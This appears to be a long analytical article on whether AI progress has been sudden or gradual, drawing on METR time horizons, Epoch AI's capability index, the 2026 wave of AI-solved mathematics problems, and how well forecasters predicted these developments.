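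The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people whose times were used for comparison were new to each project, so an employee who knows the code would often be faster. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that many who share the graph take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR itself denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean that AI could automate all jobs.

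METR's biggest difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress even at the fastest recent rate. Three months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

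The rate of progress is more certain than any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

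A doubling of the time horizon may also reflect more improvement at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A burst of doublings between 2 and 30 minutes could come from METR's choice of tasks rather than from a burst of progress in AI.

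### Progress became faster in 2024

On the ECI, progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the record scores and found that the fit was best with the break in April 2024, when the rate rose by about 90 percent, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. In another Epoch AI analysis, the best score rose 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among non-reasoning models.

The two analyses agree about the recent rate, but the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, five months after the break. Either the fitted date is a few months off, which is quite possible with so few records, or something besides reasoning models also contributed.

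Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully on four metrics: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Then they added the next data point and repeated the process.

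On three of the metrics, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so we can't tell from these data whether progress changed speed once or is still speeding up. The two possibilities would lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

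WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently been training for. The other three metrics depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and so suit reinforcement learning. This suggests the speed-up may be narrower than it looks. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

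METR's time horizons also began to grow faster. They had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold per year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth per year. That is a 75 percent increase in speed, while Epoch AI estimates a 40 percent increase beginning in October 2024. Epoch AI's analysis included models only through December 2025, which may explain part of the difference.

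In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but they were also getting harder to measure, according to the update's full title. All these trends describe released models, and companies' internal models may be more advanced. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace inside one company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

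### Looking for jumps in single releases

A trend can speed up without any jump, so single releases need to be checked for jumps separately. The formula for the size of a jump also applies here, with months in place of years.

In June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the ECI record, at 130.0. Twelve weeks later OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the record would have risen by about 1.4 points. The remaining 5.3 points equal about ten and a half months of progress at that rate. Given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score, the gain beyond the trend could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months.

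The full version of o1 followed in December with a score of 142.7, which put the record about 19 months ahead of the old trend. This departure, spread over two releases, is the largest in the index since GPT-4 came out.

After that, progress looks surprisingly even. Eleven more models set records between January 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI's o3 was the furthest ahead of the new trend of 14 points a year, by a little over a month and a half.

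Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to make a larger leap on METR's tasks. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. With a doubling time of four months, that increase would normally take five months, which puts Opus 4.6 about two and a half months ahead of the trend. But its confidence interval is so wide that it could be anywhere from two months behind the trend to a year ahead.

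### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

An average over many skills can hide a jump in one of them, and cybersecurity is the best-known candidate for such a jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could secure their own software first.

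Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into an index like the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later the same month, was about three months ahead.

Some people had doubted the leap because the two models got similar scores in early comparisons. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Several comparisons had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks were so close to saturated that a better model could score only slightly higher. The gap became clear only when newer and harder benchmarks appeared. It is a little worrying that a seven-month jump in a dangerous skill was hard to see at first.

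How sudden the results look also depends on the scoring. On a benchmark that counts only complete successes at multi-step scenarios, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero, while Mythos Preview scored 29 percent. As with the ten-step task, those zeros could hide a lot of progress on individual steps.

It's less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Compared with their 2025 rate, twenty-one large organizations disclosed well over twice as many serious flaws in April and more than three and a half times as many in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to people who would look for such flaws, and many more people searching will find more flaws with any decent tool. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.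 The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI seems right to conclude that there was a clear jump in exploiting flaws and an uncertain one in finding them. Even the clear jump is small compared with that of the *Great Eastern*. Seven months could still matter a great deal to someone who has to patch software before attackers get a similar model.

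### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It set an ECI record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter two days later, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain equals 4.3 months of progress. Astra had come out roughly two months earlier, in September, so about two months of that progress was expected, and Fable 5.2 was between two and three months ahead of that pace.

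That jump is bigger than any of the eleven steps between the start of 2025 and June 2026, but the uncertainty is bigger still. If both scores are uncertain by about 3 points, as for earlier leading models, Fable 5.2 could be anything from a month behind schedule to six months ahead. Both scores also have to come from the same edition of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166, and comparing 174 with that older figure would roughly double the jump. The lead didn't last. Epoch AI reported on November 17 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about the same score.

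Fable 5.2's result on the Remote Labor Index looks more dramatic. This benchmark tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best system scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's launch announcement reports a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

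Suppose the best score rose from 2.5 to 21 percent in the 11 months before Astra came out. If it rose in a straight line, it gained about 1.7 points a month, and the next 20 points would have taken about a year. Fable 5.2 came out two months after Astra, so its result was about ten months ahead of schedule. If the score was instead doubling about every three and a half months, Fable 5.2's result is one more doubling, and it came about a month and a half early.

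Two points aren't enough to determine which curve is right. An exponential can't continue for long on a scale that ends at 100 percent, but we can't rule it out while scores are below 40 percent. AI Impacts wouldn't call either jump robust, because the earlier trend is much too short.

Experience with the model suggests that the gain depends on the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says it isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. That kind of improvement would show up on a benchmark of whole freelance projects, but someone who mainly asks for help with emails might not notice it.

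### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the strongest candidate for a real discontinuity. In mid-2024, AI systems still found high school mathematics challenging, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students. That month, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, was about 5 percent. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 fourteen months later.

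By then, AI was solving problems that no person had solved. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometric claim open since 1946. After that, according to The Decoder, hardly a day passed without more news about AI in mathematics. In late July, two people announced, a week apart, that two conjectures were false, one 30 years old and the other 153. OpenAI published ten more results on August 1, and in October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Within a day, it withdrew three of the papers and revised 14 (Grossman, 2026, *Mathslopapocalypse*).

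On November 20 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's internal Claude models. The conjecture, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the wave. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

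Over those 34 years, mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of the problems. At that rate, another 32 would have taken more than 34 years. They took half a year, a jump of more than 33 years. By AI Impacts' thresholds, this is a "substantial" discontinuity but not a "large" one. No other result in the recent record of AI comes close to a jump of this size.

### Was it really a jump of 34 years?

The size of this jump depends a lot on the baseline. Before 2026, the record was four problems from the list resolved in one year. At that rate, 32 problems would take eight years, and the jump shrinks to seven and a half years, which is below the ten-year threshold. The best earlier year is a harsh comparison, though, because it's normal for solutions to come unevenly.

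Another concern is that djbinder chose the metric in December 2026, when everyone already knew that something unusual had happened. Someone who searches for the most striking count after the event will usually find one. But ranking problems by mentions is a natural choice, and it doesn't obviously favor the problems that AI is good at. He also checked whether AI was mainly looking for counterexamples, which can be a narrower skill than proving theorems. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

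Counts of solved problems can also rise without any new proofs. A website tracks the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because someone found or checked a proof that was already years old. Results also vary in importance, so Epoch AI sorts its own collection of open problems into tiers with the help of mathematicians (*About FrontierMath*).

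FrontierMath's Tier 4 avoids the problem of hindsight because Epoch AI created it before the wave. But its scores can't show the size of a jump, because there is no earlier trend to compare them with and the rise from 5 to 97.6 percent in fourteen months could have been gradual.

The 32 solutions also came from several systems over six months, and some came from people who relied heavily on AI. This looks more like the start of a much faster trend than a jump, which is a single advance. The trend can't last on this metric, though, because at most 68 of the hundred problems were left, and at 64 a year they would run out in little over a year.

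A sudden increase in effort could explain part of the wave. Companies aimed their best models at famous problems all at once, as the release of 722 papers in one day suggests. Yet the solutions were cheap. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI put the computing cost of its ten August results at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. That figure excludes the cost of training the model and presumably of failed attempts on other problems. But at such prices, spending more on each problem can't have made the difference. A model from a year earlier would mostly have failed on any budget a mathematics department could afford.

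The best argument against a jump is that steadily improving ability may have reached the level at which many open problems become solvable. Suppose the difficulty of a hundred open problems follows a bell curve, and AI ability rises by one standard deviation every six months. When ability is three standard deviations below the average difficulty, AI can solve none of the problems. Over the next three half-years, it solves 2, then 14, then 34 more. The number solved in each period rises sharply, even though ability grows at a constant rate.

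This fits the history rather well. Models went from high school problems to Olympiad problems to research-level exercises, and solved several minor Erdős problems before any famous ones. It also fits the broader scores. Lee gives Astra, which helped to produce a 34-year jump in solved problems, 170 on a version of the ECI that covers only mathematics. That was a record, but only 4 points above its overall score, or about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

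Crossing a threshold still produces a real jump. The conjectures are settled, and a mathematician who had spent a career on one of them saw it solved in an afternoon. But because there was a threshold, the amount of warning depended on what people tracked. Someone who tracked only famous problems would have seen nothing until early 2026, while someone who tracked Olympiad and research-level tests would have seen two years of rapid progress. Even then, they might not have known where the threshold was, because nobody can say how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it.

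### Work that a computer can't check

Other abilities improved much less than mathematics. Astra scored 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra took about half as long per task.

Leading models do worst at work that needs judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are harder to train for such work because no program can check whether a research idea is good, and people may need months to find out.

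Epoch AI got a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on real tasks from the organization. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. This was in November 2026, the same month AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

So a model can be superhuman at proving theorems and still not be good enough to replace a research assistant. This is strong evidence that the jump in mathematics was not a jump in every ability. It also means that a high ECI score or a long time horizon is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job.

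But "none met the standard" is an all-or-nothing score, so it could hide a lot of progress on ordinary work, just as the zeros on the cybersecurity benchmark could hide improvement there. On the Remote Labor Index, where the standard is also a human professional's work, the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. If the tasks at Epoch AI are somewhat harder than those freelance projects, models could fail nearly all of them one year and pass many the next.

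## What forecasters expected and what happened

To find out whether people saw an advance coming, we need predictions they wrote down beforehand, preferably with probabilities. For older technologies we mostly have remarks, but some of them come from leading experts at the time.

### Nuclear energy and powered flight

On September 12, 1933, *The Times* of London reported a speech by Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method physicists had at the time, which was to fire charged particles at atoms. So few particles hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released.

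Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and soon thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

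Szilard didn't know which element would do this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After years of disappointing experiments, he wrote to the Admiralty on December 21, 1938, suggesting that it withdraw the patent. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were finishing a paper reporting that they had found barium in uranium bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Szilard heard the news in January and told the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

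For five years the idea of a chain reaction was secret, and nobody knew the fact that made it practical. Then, for about a year, anyone who read the physics journals could follow the subject, until American physicists began withholding their papers in 1940. An attentive outsider therefore had some warning of the huge jump in explosive power in 1945, but experts still disagreed about what the published results meant. Szilard later recalled that in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, and Fermi went on to lead the team that produced one in 1942.

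The doubts about flight were also reasonable. In September 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *McClure's Magazine* that a machine able to carry a man would require a new metal or a new force. Doubling every dimension of a flyer multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight, so a design that works for a bird may fail for anything much bigger. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can stay up by flying about 41 percent faster.

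Wilbur Wright was also pessimistic that year. The glider he and his brother Orville tested in the summer of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903, after testing model wings in a small wind tunnel they had built and finding out which shapes worked. They shared their wind tunnel measurements with few people, so Newcomb couldn't have used them, and Wilbur made his own prediction before they had made any.

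Flight was a great surprise, but Grace estimates that the first aeroplane would not have been much of a jump in speed even if it could have crossed an ocean. Nuclear weapons were a jump, and they also surprised most people.

### Would there be a warning?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky used these cases to argue that a breakthrough can look fifty years away to leading experts when it is two years away, and that it usually looks even further off to everyone else. We should therefore not expect experts to agree that AGI is close before it arrives.

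The title refers to an experiment from the 1960s in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave the building without looking foolish, and he expects no equivalent for AGI.

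The cases show that a technology looking far away is weak evidence that it is, even when it looks that way to the person building it. But they don't show that AGI is near, because most things that look fifty years away probably are, and Yudkowsky chose cases in which the doubters were wrong.

### Forecasts that were too early

Optimists have made equally embarrassing predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both took about forty years, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that a program solved in 1996. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

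Driverless cars are a more recent example. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2021, human drivers still provided nearly all of Lyft's rides.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had judged by September 2026, only one had come true, a prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the website selects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme.

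In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. He found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Nearly everyone else had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### The MATH benchmark and the Olympiad

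In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest with $30,000 in prizes. One question was about MATH, a benchmark of problems from high school mathematics competitions, on which the best score was 6.9 percent. The median forecast was 12.7 percent for June 2022 and 52 percent for June 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3 percent, close to the score forecasters had expected three years later.

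Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress than the forecasters did. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), he reported that the forecasters had also been too low on the MMLU exam questions, predicting 57.1 percent when the result was 67.5. But they were too high on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures, predicting 70.4 percent when the best system reached 66.6.

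Minerva's result probably involved a change the forecasters couldn't have extrapolated. Google took an existing language model and trained it further on scientific and mathematical text. It then had the model write out its reasoning many times and used the most common answer. The evidence that the last two techniques work so well came out only in 2022, after the forecasts.

Around the same time, Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level.

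This result favors Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two. Someone who began with even odds on which of them understood AI progress better should move to about 67 percent for Yudkowsky. Christiano had said in advance that the evidence would be about this strong. Neither man had said gold was likely. Christiano had separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at less than 4 percent, and in 2025 the models failed to solve it.

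### A tournament of experts and superforecasters

The largest early test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on various global risks and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened on four AI questions:

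| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions are closely related, and anyone who underestimated language models in general would get all of them wrong. It is therefore fairer to count this as one large mistake than as four. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four things would happen, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500.

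The participants expected too much from climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024 machines captured about 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

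Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. The median of all forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the program either.

### People who expected fast progress

A survey of forecasts for 2025 had a very different group of participants. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They did rather well on benchmarks:

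| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

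Some of the starting scores rose while the survey was open. OpenAI's o3 raised the record on FrontierMath to 24 percent and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 percent, so respondents who knew about o3 had an easier task.

The forecasters did worse on some effects outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help with such weapons. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

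Whether a result is a surprise depends on whose forecast it is compared with. Todd, who joined a different panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The 2025 score was on schedule for the 421 respondents but more than a year early for Todd, even though he made his forecast later and was more bullish than most of his panel.

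Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, because it wasn't clear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also expected a rise from 2 to 4 percent to be followed by one from 10 to 12, when a doubling would have taken the score from 10 to 20.

### Mathematics again

Almost nobody expected what happened in mathematics in 2026. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054.

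Todd's panel was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its design. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median probabilities as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

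The panel's written reasons are more useful than the medians. Skeptics pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, which is a sensible base rate if the people and tools stay the same. Others thought language models could apply known techniques but couldn't produce the new concepts such a problem would need. Some gave low numbers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which seemed to them to make the early dates nearly impossible. The low median may therefore partly reflect how people read the question rather than what they thought AI could do.

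DeepMind's chief executive had also given a public hint in January 2025, when he said that his company, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Panelists with high forecasts often cited his statement as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as self-promotion. But in June 2025 the president of the institute that awards the prizes said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Outsiders had to decide which of two well-placed people to believe, as readers of *The Times* would have had to in 1933 if Szilard had published.

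In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed a superforecaster from the panel, who said the question hadn't seemed unusually hard at the time. He added that the real test of difficulty is how accurate people's forecasts turn out to be.

Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen also disagreed about how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. Silver predicted 10 to 15 years and Cowen one or two, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that Cowen was probably closer. Its comparison of AI with superforecasters is shaky because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate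 from those.

### Choosing the wrong trend

A forecast can fail because the trend changed after the forecast was made, or because the forecaster extended the wrong trend. It can also fail because the forecaster was too confident and gave too little weight to either possibility. A single bad result is rarely enough to tell which of these was the cause. Someone who gives each of ten unrelated events a 10 percent chance should expect one of them, on average, to happen.

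Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a fairly clear case of choosing the wrong trend. She follows the field closely and came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. When she made the forecast on January 14, 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured, at 50 percent success, was about five hours. Her median forecast for the record by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

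Cotra explains that the long-run trend would have given somewhat under 20 hours, and that she raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. A doubling time of four months would have turned five hours into 40, the upper end of her range.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. This was still below Cotra's forecast, but one more doubling would bring it to 24 hours, and ten months remained. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. But if the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's wide interval, ten months of doubling every seven months would give only about 14 hours, and doubling every four months would give 30. Cotra based her new guess partly on the tasks themselves. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

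A larger group seems to have made the same choice a few months later. In a LEAP survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, experts predicted a year-end record of 3.4 hours for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)).

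Starting from 1.5 hours in April, doubling every seven months gives about 3.5 hours by the end of December, and doubling every four months gives about 6.4. The panel's medians match the slower trend almost exactly, though its members may have reached them in other ways. Todd had predicted six hours.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has overestimated the pace of progress in some forecasts and underestimated it in others. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent within months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median forecast to 2028.

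In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. They had expected a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best was 74.5 percent. AI's contribution to software research was also behind their prediction. With more data, they later raised the overall estimate to about 75 percent, and by August 2026 to between 70 and 90 percent.

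The project's forecasts also moved both earlier and later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for this earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of Opus 4.6 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August his median was November 2027, while his colleagues' were January 2029 and January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Revisions in both directions aren't a bad sign, because forecasters who always revise in the same direction should have moved further the first time.

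The main forecasting miss came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

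They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI researchers so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose them. Kokotajlo previously gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

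Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss and reached no firm conclusion. Their model may have assumed too weak a link between better AI and faster research, or progress inside Anthropic may really have departed from its earlier trend. The 1.7 is also an inference from a rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3, AI's share of it can't be 1.7, and the forecast missed by much less, or perhaps not at all.

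Some observers were less surprised. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but complained that people should have treated it as important months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. He also thought some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

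LEAP's experts expect AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does. In the spring of 2026 they gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median year for it was 2050. They answered before the summer's mathematical results and METR's report, and they define AGI differently from the AI Futures Project. But even a fairly large revision to their forecast would leave the two groups many years apart.

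## What changes when AI does AI research

One reason forecasts of AGI differ by decades is that some forecasters expect AI to take over the research that improves AI. People have done most of that research so far, so its pace has depended on how many researchers there are and how fast they work. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and disputes the word "unquestionably".

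The loop Good described, in which AI improves AI research, which yields better AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Weak loops of this kind are common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. But engineers still do much of the work, so their speed limits the process. If AI did all the research, human ingenuity would no longer limit how fast AI improves.

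Even if AI could do all the research, progress might not speed up. A better system is a better researcher, but it also faces harder problems, because earlier systems have already made the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish AI that can do all the research from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips.

### When better AI speeds up progress

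Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI methods, so that *A* doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same result. Let *R* be research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

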